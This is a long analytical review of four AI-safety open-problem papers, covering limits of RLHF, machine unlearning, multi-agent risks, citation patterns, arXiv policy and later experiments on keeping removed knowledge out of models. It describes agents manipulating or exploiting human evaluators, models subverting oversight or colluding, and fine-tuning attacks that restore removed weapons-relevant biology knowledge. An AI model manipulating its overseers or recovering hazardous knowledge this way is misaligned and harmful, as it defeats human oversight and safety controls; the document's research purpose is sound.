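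P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the left side is 0.6, then R(A) − R(B) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the reward model learns that A is slightly better. It would learn the same difference if R(B) were 10,000.

The last training step can turn this slight preference into near certainty. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

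If evaluators notice B's value with probability p, its average rating is 10p, which beats A when p is above 10%. But B wins most comparisons only when p is above 50%. Between 10% and 50%, B's median rating is 0, so comparisons favor A even though B has the higher average. Casper and colleagues describe the general effect as training for a high median instead of a high average.

Evaluators first overlook B's value, which lowers its average from 10 to 4, and comparisons then wrongly rank A, with an average of 1, above B. Only the second error comes from the type of feedback, and developers can fix it without abandoning RLHF. They could collect ratings, or ask evaluators to mark on a slider how strongly they prefer one answer. The slider would record a preference of 9 for B in 40% of cases and of 1 for A in the rest, an average of 3 in B's favour. Casper and colleagues call the added burden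 of collecting this information fundamental. Scores take more effort to give, and the slider also requires a more complicated model of each person.

For a related limit, Casper and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2016), who proved that a mixture of several people's reward functions cannot be recovered from pairwise choices without additional context. Developers can provide such context by recording who made each choice, and Casper and colleagues list several existing algorithms that model evaluators individually. They add that no such algorithm can align one system with groups whose views conflict.

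### Room for progress in RLHF

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers robots and games as well as language models. They acknowledge that researchers debate whether RLHF can solve alignment problems, and mention two pitfalls: an agent may manipulate the person teaching it, or exploit that person's errors of judgement. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for details. They still consider RLHF an important early step and a foundation to build on.

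The two groups mostly agree on the facts but compare RLHF with different things. Kaufmann and colleagues start from the older practice of writing a reward function by hand, which has produced agents that exploited flaws in a simulation or quit a game early to avoid losing points. A reward learned from people is a clear improvement on that. Casper and colleagues agree, but they ask whether RLHF is enough to make a deployed system safe, which even the best available method might not be.

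The accounts differ on two points. Kaufmann and colleagues say developers benefit from being able to evaluate a reward model in isolation, while Casper and colleagues write that direct evaluation is impossible when nobody knows the true reward. Both can be right, since a developer can check whether a reward model predicts new human choices, but not whether those choices were good. On feedback during training, Kaufmann and colleagues expect it to help the reward function adjust as the agent's behaviour changes. Casper and colleagues warn that it can also reinforce the reward model's errors, but they label that problem tractable, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

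Kaufmann and colleagues also review mathematical guarantees, which seem to directly answer claims of impossibility. Zhu and colleagues, for example, show that a policy learned from n comparisons falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The learner has to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across the rewards that fit the data. A learner that trusts the best-fitting reward may fail.

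The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the score in that formula is what developers want to maximise. In the example with A and B, the second assumption is false, so more comparisons would only reinforce the wrong answer. Which kind of feedback works better depends on the errors people make. Kaufmann and colleagues also report work by Ji and colleagues, who showed that under a particular pattern of errors in people's ratings, learning from ratings left a constant gap, while learning from comparisons left a gap that shrank with more data.

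The hardest problem on the list is judging work beyond human ability. Whether it limits RLHF depends partly on how RLHF is defined. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work that popularised RLHF, described the method in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would help researchers work on harder problems. Among these he mentioned debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems. If feedback from a person with such help still counts as human feedback, the limit may not apply to RLHF as a whole. Casper and colleagues list AI assistance among the ways to replace or supplement parts of RLHF, but they point out that it can't be a complete solution, because someone must first make sure the assisting AI is aligned.

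Anwar and colleagues treat the same proposals as unfinished research. They object that most of the proposals rely on dividing a hard task into easier parts, although most real tasks are unlikely to divide cleanly. They say one could argue that a theory of whether AI systems can subvert the oversight matters more than tests of whether the oversight works. They do not say that any of the proposals must fail.

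### Unlearning and the return of abilities

Barez and colleagues spread their main argument over the introduction and three parts of Section 4. It has four steps:

1. A piece of knowledge, such as a fact, sits in a fairly local part of a model. An ability draws on many pieces, sometimes from different fields, so it is spread more widely.
2. Each piece can be harmless and useful alone, as basic programming concepts are.
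3. Unlearning is supposed to leave unrelated abilities intact, so the model keeps these pieces.
4. A model that keeps the pieces may combine them again, for example into a way of breaking into a computer.

If this is right, developers have to choose between leaving the dangerous ability within reach and removing knowledge that honest users need.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on the model, because a weak model may know every ingredient and still be unable to combine them, while a model that reasons well needs fewer hints. The limit is therefore likely to tighten as models improve. The relearning experiments don't test the fourth step.

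Barez and colleagues conclude that this is an inherent limitation that unlearning "cannot fully address". As with RLHF, the word "fully" leaves room for partial protection. Removing a recipe may still help if a user then has to lead the model through fifty steps instead of asking one question. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they describe unlearning as one part of a broader safety framework. They do not estimate how much protection it would give, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to pay for it.

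The paper reaches different conclusions about the four uses of unlearning it considers. For dangerous knowledge, the argument above applies. For jailbreaks, unlearning can remove specific weaknesses, such as the effects of poisoned data, but other ways around the safeguards come from functions the model needs. The paper argues that a model's values emerge from everything it knows, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably change them. Privacy is the most promising use because the target is a specific record. This ranking is based on how easily developers can trace the target to its source. Single training examples are the easiest to trace, followed by knowledge that many examples share, then knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally abilities that no particular example taught.

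The recommendation to use unlearning for data removal has less support than the warning about capabilities. Barez and colleagues say in Section 2.4 that privacy is not their focus because earlier surveys covered it. One serious difficulty they mention there is that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while existing tests can establish only that a model has probably lost the information. So data removal is the better use by comparison, but they have not shown that unlearning removes data well enough to satisfy a court.

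In Section 2.2, Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how developers train and test it, so that it can't use this knowledge against the developers. This is more hopeful than their own argument allows, because a capable model could presumably infer much of that knowledge from general facts about AI, just as it could rebuild an exploit from programming concepts. They don't discuss this possibility.

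Anwar and colleagues' verdicts in Section 3.2 are shorter and more provisional. They write that safety fine-tuning does not necessarily make a model safe, because the model keeps undesirable knowledge and abilities, and a small amount of further training can undo the safety training. Their summary adds that current approaches can reinforce undesirable behaviour and that adversarial training alone is unlikely to be adequate. These judgements cover existing methods and do not rule out better ones.

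The two papers suggest different next steps. Anwar and colleagues hope that methods that act directly on a model's internal knowledge may allow deeper forgetting, and they call for ways to edit capabilities as well as facts. Barez and colleagues report that such interventions often have unintended effects on other abilities. They want researchers to find alternatives to unlearning for capability control, but their conclusion doesn't specify any. The survey's question 76 includes one candidate, "task-blocking" models, which developers would pretrain to resist learning particular harmful tasks. The fourth step of the argument is a problem for that idea too, because a model that can't learn a task directly might still be able to do it by combining other tasks.

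### The word "fundamental"

Of the three groups writing about methods, only Casper and colleagues define "fundamental" as a limit on what a method can do. Anwar and colleagues call their 18 challenges foundational, meaning that it would be very difficult to assure the safety of language models without overcoming them, and soon afterwards call the same challenges fundamental. In Section 3.4 they use "fundamental challenges" for four problems that every method of interpreting models has to overcome, such as the fact that neural networks need not use human concepts. Here the word means basic and important, and the problems are meant to be solved. But in the heading of Section 2.7.4, "How Fundamental Are Safety-Performance Trade-offs?", the word seems to mean unavoidable.

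Barez and colleagues often use the word "limit" but never define it. They call their subject "open problems" in the title and "inherent constraints" in the conclusion, although a problem is not open if an inherent constraint makes it unsolvable. They also describe "fundamental limits" on fully automated unlearning, then suggest that human oversight may help, so these are limits of automation rather than of unlearning.

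Hammond and colleagues discuss risks rather than a single method, and they ask whether each kind of failure will shrink as AI improves. They expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, because the agents want the same thing. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that clash with the outcome people want. Future experiments could contradict these forecasts, which makes them more useful than calling a limit "fundamental" without giving a reason, a claim that is hard to test.

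### Limits of the documents themselves

| Document | Where the authors state its limits | Main omissions they admit | Warning that it may date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Section 5.1, about 500 words | Speculative challenges, other AI systems, cooperative AI | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | Scattered remarks | Detailed policy proposals | Yes, in a clause |
| Barez and colleagues | A remark in Section 2.4 | Privacy | No |
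| Hammond and colleagues | Title page and Section 1 | Alignment of single agents, benefits of multi-agent systems | None in the statement of scope |

Anwar and colleagues state their limits most fully. In Section 5.1 they say their agenda is not exhaustive and leaves out speculative challenges in favour of imminent and relatively undisputed ones. They exclude AI systems that are not based on language models, such as recommender systems and robots. They also omit several research programmes, including the general theory of deep learning, the theory of agency, and provably safe systems. They admit that their focus is mainly technical, and that putting the social challenges in a separate chapter oversimplifies how technical and social challenges interact. They also acknowledge a bias towards the United States, Europe and China, particularly in the section on governance.

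Section 5.1 excludes cooperative AI, the study of how to build systems that help people and machines cooperate. The exclusion is not complete, because question 62 is about using contracts and reputation to increase cooperation.

They also expect the list to become outdated, because progress in language models may solve some challenges as a side effect, change the form of others and create new ones. They don't predict which challenges these will be, so a newcomer can't act on the warning.

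Section 5.1, on limitations, discusses the survey's breadth but not how briefly it treats the subjects it includes, such as unlearning, which gets two paragraphs. The caveat that the survey is not comprehensive in any area appears about a hundred pages earlier, in the reader's guide.

Casper and colleagues' paper has no section on its own limitations. In the introduction, they say that future developments will supersede some of their technical claims. They also say that they focus on language models and on RLHF as a practical tool, not as a way to study alignment. They leave more specific policy proposals to others.

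Their most candid admission is in Appendix A, where they correct the formal model from their own Section 2. In the simple version, a person H gives feedback

y = f(H, x, ε)

on an example x, with some random noise ε. This assumes a single person with a fixed reward function who sees everything relevant. In the corrected version, feedback is

y = f(v(π, x), H, c)

where v is what the person can see of the model π and the example x, the person H comes from a varied group, and c is the context in which that person judges. The robotic hand that fooled its evaluators is a case where v(π, x) left out the third dimension. The correction describes the process better, but it doesn't tell developers how to estimate v or c.

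Barez and colleagues say the least about their own paper's limits. Apart from the remark on privacy, they do not discuss what they left out or how quickly their claims may date. This omission matters more in their paper than in the others because readers can easily mistake its hypotheses about how safety measures interact for findings. A short note separating observations from hypotheses would have been more useful than another open problem.

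Hammond and colleagues state their caveats at the start. They describe their technical perspective as limited, partly because of their own expertise, and say that their seven risk factors may overlap and may not be complete. They exclude risks from single systems, including the alignment of individual agents. They also admit that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, which could include wider access to AI, help with human cooperation and new ways to make single agents safe. A policymaker deciding whether to restrict such systems would therefore need another source on their benefits. According to the title page, the author list is so long that being on it does not imply agreement with every claim. The 44 names are therefore evidence of wide consultation, but not of unanimous agreement on any particular point.

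## How often and for what the documents are cited

A later paper can cite a list of open problems because it works on one of them, or to support a statement in its introduction that AI safety is hard. Both count equally toward the citation total, so comparing the survey with the dedicated papers requires knowing how often other researchers cite each document and what they cite it for.

### Totals and the age of the documents

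Citation totals are comparable only if they come from the same service on the same date, because services such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar search different collections. No such set was available for the four documents, so this section does not compare their totals or monthly rates. The known release dates differ enough that totals alone would be misleading.

| Document | First posted | Age on 5 December 2026 |
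|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | 27 July 2023 | 40 months |
| Anwar and colleagues | 15 April 2024 | 32 months |
| Barez and colleagues | 9 January 2025 | 23 months |
| Hammond and colleagues | February 2025 | about 22 months |

If each paper had 400 citations, a figure chosen only for illustration, the RLHF paper would have gained about 10 a month and the unlearning paper about 17.

Dividing by months is still a crude correction, because the number of papers that could cite anything has grown. All four documents are on arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The RLHF paper has existed about 1.8 times as long as the unlearning paper, but if growth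 was steady between those months, only about 1.5 times as many papers have reached arXiv in its lifetime. A monthly rate therefore makes the younger documents look more cited relative to the older ones than they should. These figures cover every field on arXiv, and AI safety may have grown faster than the rest.

There is also an error in the other direction, which does not necessarily cancel the first. A new paper collects few citations in its first months because the people who will cite it are still writing, and those months are a larger share of the time since publication for a recent paper than for an older one.

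Some documents also exist in more than one version, and a citation service splits their citation counts if it doesn't treat the versions as one work. The RLHF paper and the survey both appeared on arXiv and then in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The survey's breadth is the largest difficulty in comparing citation counts. Its count would include papers on jailbreaks, interpretability or AI governance that are unrelated to the three shared subjects, whereas nearly everyone who cites the unlearning paper presumably does so for unlearning. Even if the survey had five times as many citations, that would not show that more people had used its two paragraphs on unlearning.

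Authors also cite their own work. The RLHF paper has 32 authors, the survey 42, the unlearning paper 19 and the multi-agent report 44, so the unlearning paper has the fewest people likely to cite it for this reason. Fifteen of the survey's authors also wrote a dedicated paper, and some of them will cite both documents in the same sentence.

### How many citations are substantive

Most citations turn out to be incidental when people read them one at a time. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, started from 20,527 papers on computational linguistics, which contained about 106,500 citations to one another. They had an expert read 465 of these citations and sort them into four classes:

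- **Related work.** The cited paper appears as background.
- **Comparison.** The new paper measures itself against the cited one.
- **Use.** The new paper relies on the cited method.
- **Extension.** The new paper builds something further on it.

Their examples all concern a 2002 paper by Collins on a way of training language-processing programs. Some later researchers listed it among several successes of its type, while others used it as a baseline, re-implemented it or extended it. All of these uses count equally in a citation total.

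Valenzuela and colleagues counted a citation as important if the citing paper used or extended the cited work, and only 14.6% of the 465 citations qualified. Sampling error gives that figure a 95% interval of about 12% to 18%, and judgement in labelling adds some more uncertainty. Two experts who separately labelled part of the sample agreed on 83.6% of citations when sorting them into four classes and 93.9% when using two.

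Other research has found similar results. Lemire (2017) quotes a review by Pride and Knoth in which studies with human annotators put the share of influential citations at 10.3%, 14.3% and 17.9%. In *Measuring academic influence* (2015), Xiaodan Zhu, Lemire and colleagues asked researchers to pick out the key references in their own papers, so that outsiders did not have to guess which ones were influential. The researchers may still have misremembered, or named a famous source instead of the one that shaped the work.

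Multiplying any of the four documents' citation totals by 14.6% would be a mistake. The sample comes from a field where much of the cited work is software or a method, which later researchers can run. A researcher can extend a list of open problems by working on one of its questions, but cannot run it, and there is no obvious equivalent of re-implementing it. The share of important citations may therefore well be lower.

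The distinction between important and incidental citations also suits this comparison poorly. One example that Valenzuela and colleagues class as incidental is a sentence that cites three papers as evidence that a certain type of model had recently proved more effective on some tasks. By the same standard, the nine works that Barez and colleagues cite for the return of unlearned knowledge would probably all count as incidental, even though their argument depends on them. A comparison of open-problem papers needs a separate class for citations that support a claim.

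Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a program to find the important citations automatically. When they set it to catch 90% of them, about 65% of the citations it flagged were correct. About 68 of the 465 citations were important, so at that setting the program would flag roughly 94, about 33 of them wrongly. It could help someone decide which citing papers to open first, but not replace reading them.

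The best single clue to whether a citation was important was how many times the citing paper mentions the cited one in each of its sections, since a mention in the methods means more than one under related work. Of the citations flagged using that clue alone, 37% were important. Similarity between the two abstracts did no better than guessing, at 14%. Two papers on the same subject often have little influence on each other.

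Shared authorship scored 22%, a little better than chance. Valenzuela and colleagues included it because people often extend their own earlier work. A comparison of the four documents should therefore report totals with and without self-citations. Deleting them would remove some citations made out of vanity, but also some from the researchers most likely to have taken up a question.

### Estimating the share of one passage

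Finding out what share of the survey's citations are for its passage on unlearning means reading citation contexts, the sentences in which later papers cite the survey. The papers should be drawn at random from all those of 2025 and 2026 that cite it, not taken from the top of a search service's list, because services often sort by popularity or relevance. The reader also has to decide whether to count papers or sentences. If one paper on unlearning mentions the survey in six sentences, counting sentences counts that paper six times.

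Each context then gets two labels, one for its subject and one for its purpose. Three purposes are enough for open-problem papers, and the examples here are invented:

- **General motivation.** "Language models raise many safety concerns." Almost any survey would do as the reference.
- **Support for a particular claim.** "Further training does not always erase what a model knows." A reader can look for the passage and check it.
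- **Taking up a stated question.** "We test whether quality-diversity fine-tuning makes agents less likely to fail together." This is the survey's question 57, and the document has supplied the research topic.

Sentences such as "unlearning remains an open problem" are hard to classify because they mention a subject but contain no claim that a reader could check in detail. They fit best under general motivation. Whoever classifies the citations needs to decide how to treat such cases beforehand, or their expectations will bias the results.

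Small samples give very wide estimates. Suppose 3 of 20 sampled contexts concern unlearning, a share of 15%. The simplest formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from just below zero to 31%, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval handles small samples better:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.15), n is the number of contexts (20) and z is 1.96. The result is about 5% to 36%.

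That range is too wide to rank anything. In an invented example, the survey has 1,000 citations and the unlearning paper has 120. If 15% of the survey's citations were for its two paragraphs on unlearning, those paragraphs would have 150, slightly more than the whole paper. But the interval runs from about 50 to 360, so they could have fewer than half as many citations as the paper or three times as many. With 200 contexts, 30 of them on unlearning, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 21%, or about 110 to 210 citations, and the order would still be uncertain.

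Finding no contexts on unlearning in a sample of 20 would also prove little, because the same formula allows a true share of up to about 16%. This matters because the passage on unlearning is only part of one of the survey's 18 challenges, and each challenge would get under 6% of citations if researchers spread them evenly.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for labeling mistakes. If two readers disagreed as often as the experts did with four classes, they would label about 3 of the 20 contexts differently, which equals the entire count in the example. Readers probably disagree less often about subject than about purpose, since it is usually clear whether a sentence is about unlearning, but a second reader is still worth the effort.

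Citation contexts also miss some influence. A student may find a topic in the survey's numbered questions but cite only the experiments closest to the final design. Open-problem papers are especially likely to go uncited in this way, because they mainly offer suggestions, and researchers have no firm custom of citing the source of a suggestion.

### Five contexts from two surveys

Five citation contexts can be sorted here. They come from two papers, the 2024 survey itself and the 2023 survey of RLHF by Kaufmann and colleagues. The sample is not random and includes no papers from 2025 or 2026. It is enough to try out the categories but not to estimate what share of citations falls into each.

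| Citing paper | Document cited | What the sentence does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | RLHF paper | A footnote recommends it as a complementary discussion | Referral |
| Anwar and colleagues | RLHF paper | Supports the statement that good human data is difficult and expensive to obtain | Particular claim |
| Anwar and colleagues | Multi-agent report | Lists it among works arguing that multi-agent safety will need deliberate effort | General motivation |
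| Anwar and colleagues | Multi-agent report | Points to Section 3.6 on abilities that appear only in groups | Particular claim |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | RLHF paper | Sends readers there for details of the method's pitfalls | Referral |

Two of the five citations are referrals, which don't fit the three purposes. In a referral, the citing authors point readers to a longer treatment of a subject instead of covering it themselves. Field-wide surveys probably do this often, since they have the most subjects to cover and the least room for each. A referral gives the dedicated paper some credit for its depth, and classifying it as general motivation would hide that.

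The citing papers do not take up a stated question in any of the five contexts. This is expected because both papers are surveys, which collect questions instead of answering them. Experimental papers are more likely to cite a document for this third purpose, so a sample for any of the four documents should record whether each citing paper is a review. Four of the five contexts also come from a paper that shares authors with the document it cites.

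These contexts also show how a summary can collect citations that might otherwise go to the original research. Anwar and colleagues cite the RLHF paper on human data, but the part they cite reports other people's studies, which receive no citation at that point. Citing a summary is convenient, and fair when the claim is broad, but it leaves readers two steps from the evidence. A later author who cited the survey for the same statement would add another step.

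Citing a finding secondhand is riskier when the finding is a number. Anyone who cites the multi-agent report for its 28% rise in petrol margins without opening the economists' study will, like the report, leave out the condition that both stations had adopted the software. Dedicated papers are more likely than field-wide surveys to cause this problem because they give more figures.

The 14.6% does not show how many citations a survey takes from the papers it summarises, because Valenzuela and colleagues did not separate surveys from other cited papers. A survey may reduce citations to its sources by replacing them in later reference lists, or it may increase them by introducing readers to papers they would not have found. For unlearning, the survey came out nearly nine months before Barez and colleagues posted their paper, so authors who wanted an open-problem reference on the subject in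 2024 could not have cited the dedicated one.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

All four documents appeared on arXiv before it changed its rules for such papers on 31 October 2025, eight months after the newest of the four, the multi-agent report. *Attention Authors* (2025), the notice arXiv published that day, requires computer science review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, to pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before submission to arXiv.

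404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv's reasoning at more length. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with language models, and it described most as "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". The four documents are entirely about open research issues, so they are far from what the moderators had in mind. But the rule applies to all review articles regardless of quality, so even a good one has to show proof of acceptance.

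arXiv presented this as firmer enforcement more than as a new policy. Its page on *Policies for specific content types* mentions reviews only in connection with books, and lists opinion pieces and "proposals for future research" among the things it typically does not accept. Moderators had accepted some reviews at their discretion, when the subject was of academic interest and the authors were known. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social impact of technology, as The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports. Other fields on arXiv may adopt the same rule if they get a similar flood.

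The rule does not distinguish field-wide surveys from dedicated papers. It would probably have applied to both the RLHF paper, since Casper and colleagues write in their abstract that they survey open problems, and the 2024 survey. Both eventually passed peer review, so the rule would only have delayed their posting on arXiv. The survey's final arXiv version is dated 6 September 2024, nearly five months after the first version and in the same month as its journal publication. Under the present rule, people could not have read or cited it on arXiv during those months.

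It is harder to say how the rule would apply to the other two. The unlearning paper reviews a literature and also argues that unlearning cannot be a complete safety solution, so it could fall under the rule on both grounds. The multi-agent report includes three new experiments, which might persuade a moderator to treat it as research. If not, the Cooperative AI Foundation would have had to rely on its own website, because there is no obvious journal for a foundation's technical report. A dedicated paper can more easily add an experiment that makes it count as research because it has only one subject to test, while a survey of 18 challenges would need many experiments.

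Open-problem papers have continued to appear by other routes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, five months after the rule took effect. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had a separate track for position papers in 2025. The track included *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025), which covers some of the same subjects as the unlearning paper. Stanford Libraries has invited the university's authors to post reviews and position papers in its repository instead, where each gets a permanent identifier immediately.

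On 1 October 2026, arXiv imposed a second restriction, limiting authors in every field to two new submissions a month as a stopgap. The limit will have little effect on groups that spend a year on one long document.

The 2025 rule changes what "months since release" means for citation counts. For the four documents, months are counted from when they were first posted. A review that goes to arXiv only after acceptance starts later, with its text already revised. One that is first posted in a university repository may collect citations there that a citation service has to match to the published version. Comparing the monthly citation rates of a 2026 survey and the 2024 one would need a correction for these differences, as well as for the growth in the number of papers and the slow first months.

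## What later experiments did with the questions

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address all three subjects: whether removed knowledge stays out of a model after further training, whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and whether different models make the same mistakes. This section treats an experiment as taking up a document's question only if the researchers cite that document. It treats the others as work on the same subject, because the researchers may well have reached the question some other way. Few of the experiments meet even this weak criterion, and those that do mostly cite the documents as background.

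### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

A little more training can still restore knowledge that was removed from a finished model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used as its baseline a common unlearning method that penalises a model for producing text from the forget corpus. It tested the model on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. After three passes through the relearning data, the unlearning score, which is 1 minus accuracy, fell from 0.74 to 0.49. Accuracy therefore rose from 26%, about what guessing among four options gives, to 51%. A defence proposed in the same paper prevented this recovery.

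Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of publicly available models that other researchers had modified with unlearning methods. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

The more durable results come from changing how developers first train the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed weapons-relevant biology from the training data of some of them. A keyword search first passed any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which let through more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then checked the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped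 everything the keyword search caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. In a second attack, the researchers used Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

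The second attack is nearly the relearning test that Barez and colleagues describe in Section 4.2 of their unlearning paper, which matches it more closely than the 2024 survey does. O'Brien and colleagues cite the unlearning paper only in a list of works on the subject, although three of the ten researchers (Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal) had co-written it. They don't cite the survey, but it comes closer than the unlearning paper to describing the treatment that passed the test. In the survey, Anwar and colleagues wrote that changes to pretraining might be more promising than unlearning, and a model that knows biology but not its dangerous parts is close to the "savant" of their question 65.

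The filtered models have clear weaknesses:

- **Supplied knowledge.** O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular biology paper to hand. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences survived further training and a supplied abstract together.
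- **Modest attacks.** O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. They expect good data to be an attacker's main difficulty, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.
- **Weak models.** They trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. For this reason they also used a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone.

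A model connected to a search engine can look up what it never learned, a problem that appears in the supplied abstracts but not among the unlearning paper's seven problem areas. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could look it up too. That is a fair reply for simple facts, but less so for facts that need expert interpretation.

#### Distillation

Filtering requires developers to find the dangerous text before training starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to treat a model that has already learned from such text. They used distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another.

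In the first experiment, the researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, aiming to then remove the Korean. They also trained an "oracle" model only on English, and trained the bilingual model to imitate it until the two gave almost identical outputs. When all the models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. But a new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ in what they can quickly recover, so testing outputs alone cannot establish that knowledge is gone.

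Lee and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the oracle with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, which is what a developer would actually have. Training a completely new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from scratch. Higher values of α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

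The results were weaker on a real model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The treated model resisted relearning WMDP material better, but it scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original training corpus.

Of the groups here, only Lee and colleagues cite both the survey and the unlearning paper. They cite Barez and colleagues as an example of recent interest in unlearning, and Anwar and colleagues for the claim that filtering pretraining data at the required scale is impractical. O'Brien and colleagues published their inexpensive filter two months later. The survey also suggests removing undiscovered abilities by imitation, which is much closer to what Lee and colleagues did than the filtering claim is, but they don't cite it for that.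 Their method still needs examples of what to forget, though.

One experiment by Lee and colleagues happens to bear on the unlearning paper's main argument, that a model can rebuild a lost ability from harmless parts. They kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a model that could combine what it kept might have recovered the rest. After the best unlearning method, the model scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the model was tiny and Barez and colleagues are worried about capable ones.

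#### Building the model for removal

The newest experiments do more than filter the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting such text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

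The figures are in millions of tokens. The third column is for token filtering, which removes individual words instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by Rathi and Radford. The fourth is for a model that went through filtering and then a standard unlearning method.

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with gradient ascent |
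|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage of gradient ascent grew with model size, from about three times filtering alone to about twenty times. Unlearning after training barely improved on filtering at any size. At the largest size, the unlearned model did worse on medical questions before the attack than the model trained with gradient ascent, which made it look more durable than it was. The loss of other knowledge was small in general text and somewhat larger in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

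The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, the model answered medical questions no worse than one with token filtering. Here 100,000 tokens were enough to defeat document filtering, but it withstood 305 million in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. The models differ in size, but the results probably differ mainly because of the measure. Matching an unfiltered model at predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts.

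Filtering also makes mistakes. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is really hazardous. The alternative proposed there is to steer dangerous knowledge into chosen parameters during training and delete those parameters afterwards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and a router that decides which of them handle each token. The router sends the dangerous material to particular experts, and the developer removes these before releasing the model. The test was 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training, and the measure was the share of the removal that survived:

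kept share = (W_B − W_250M) / (W_B − W_0)

W_B is the original model's accuracy on WMDP, W_0 is its accuracy just after removal, and W_250M is its accuracy after post-training. For example, if a model dropped from 60% to 30% and then climbed back to 45%, it would have kept half of the removal. The model with detachable experts kept most of the removal, while the ordinary unlearning methods lost most of it because post-training changes the same weights they had changed.

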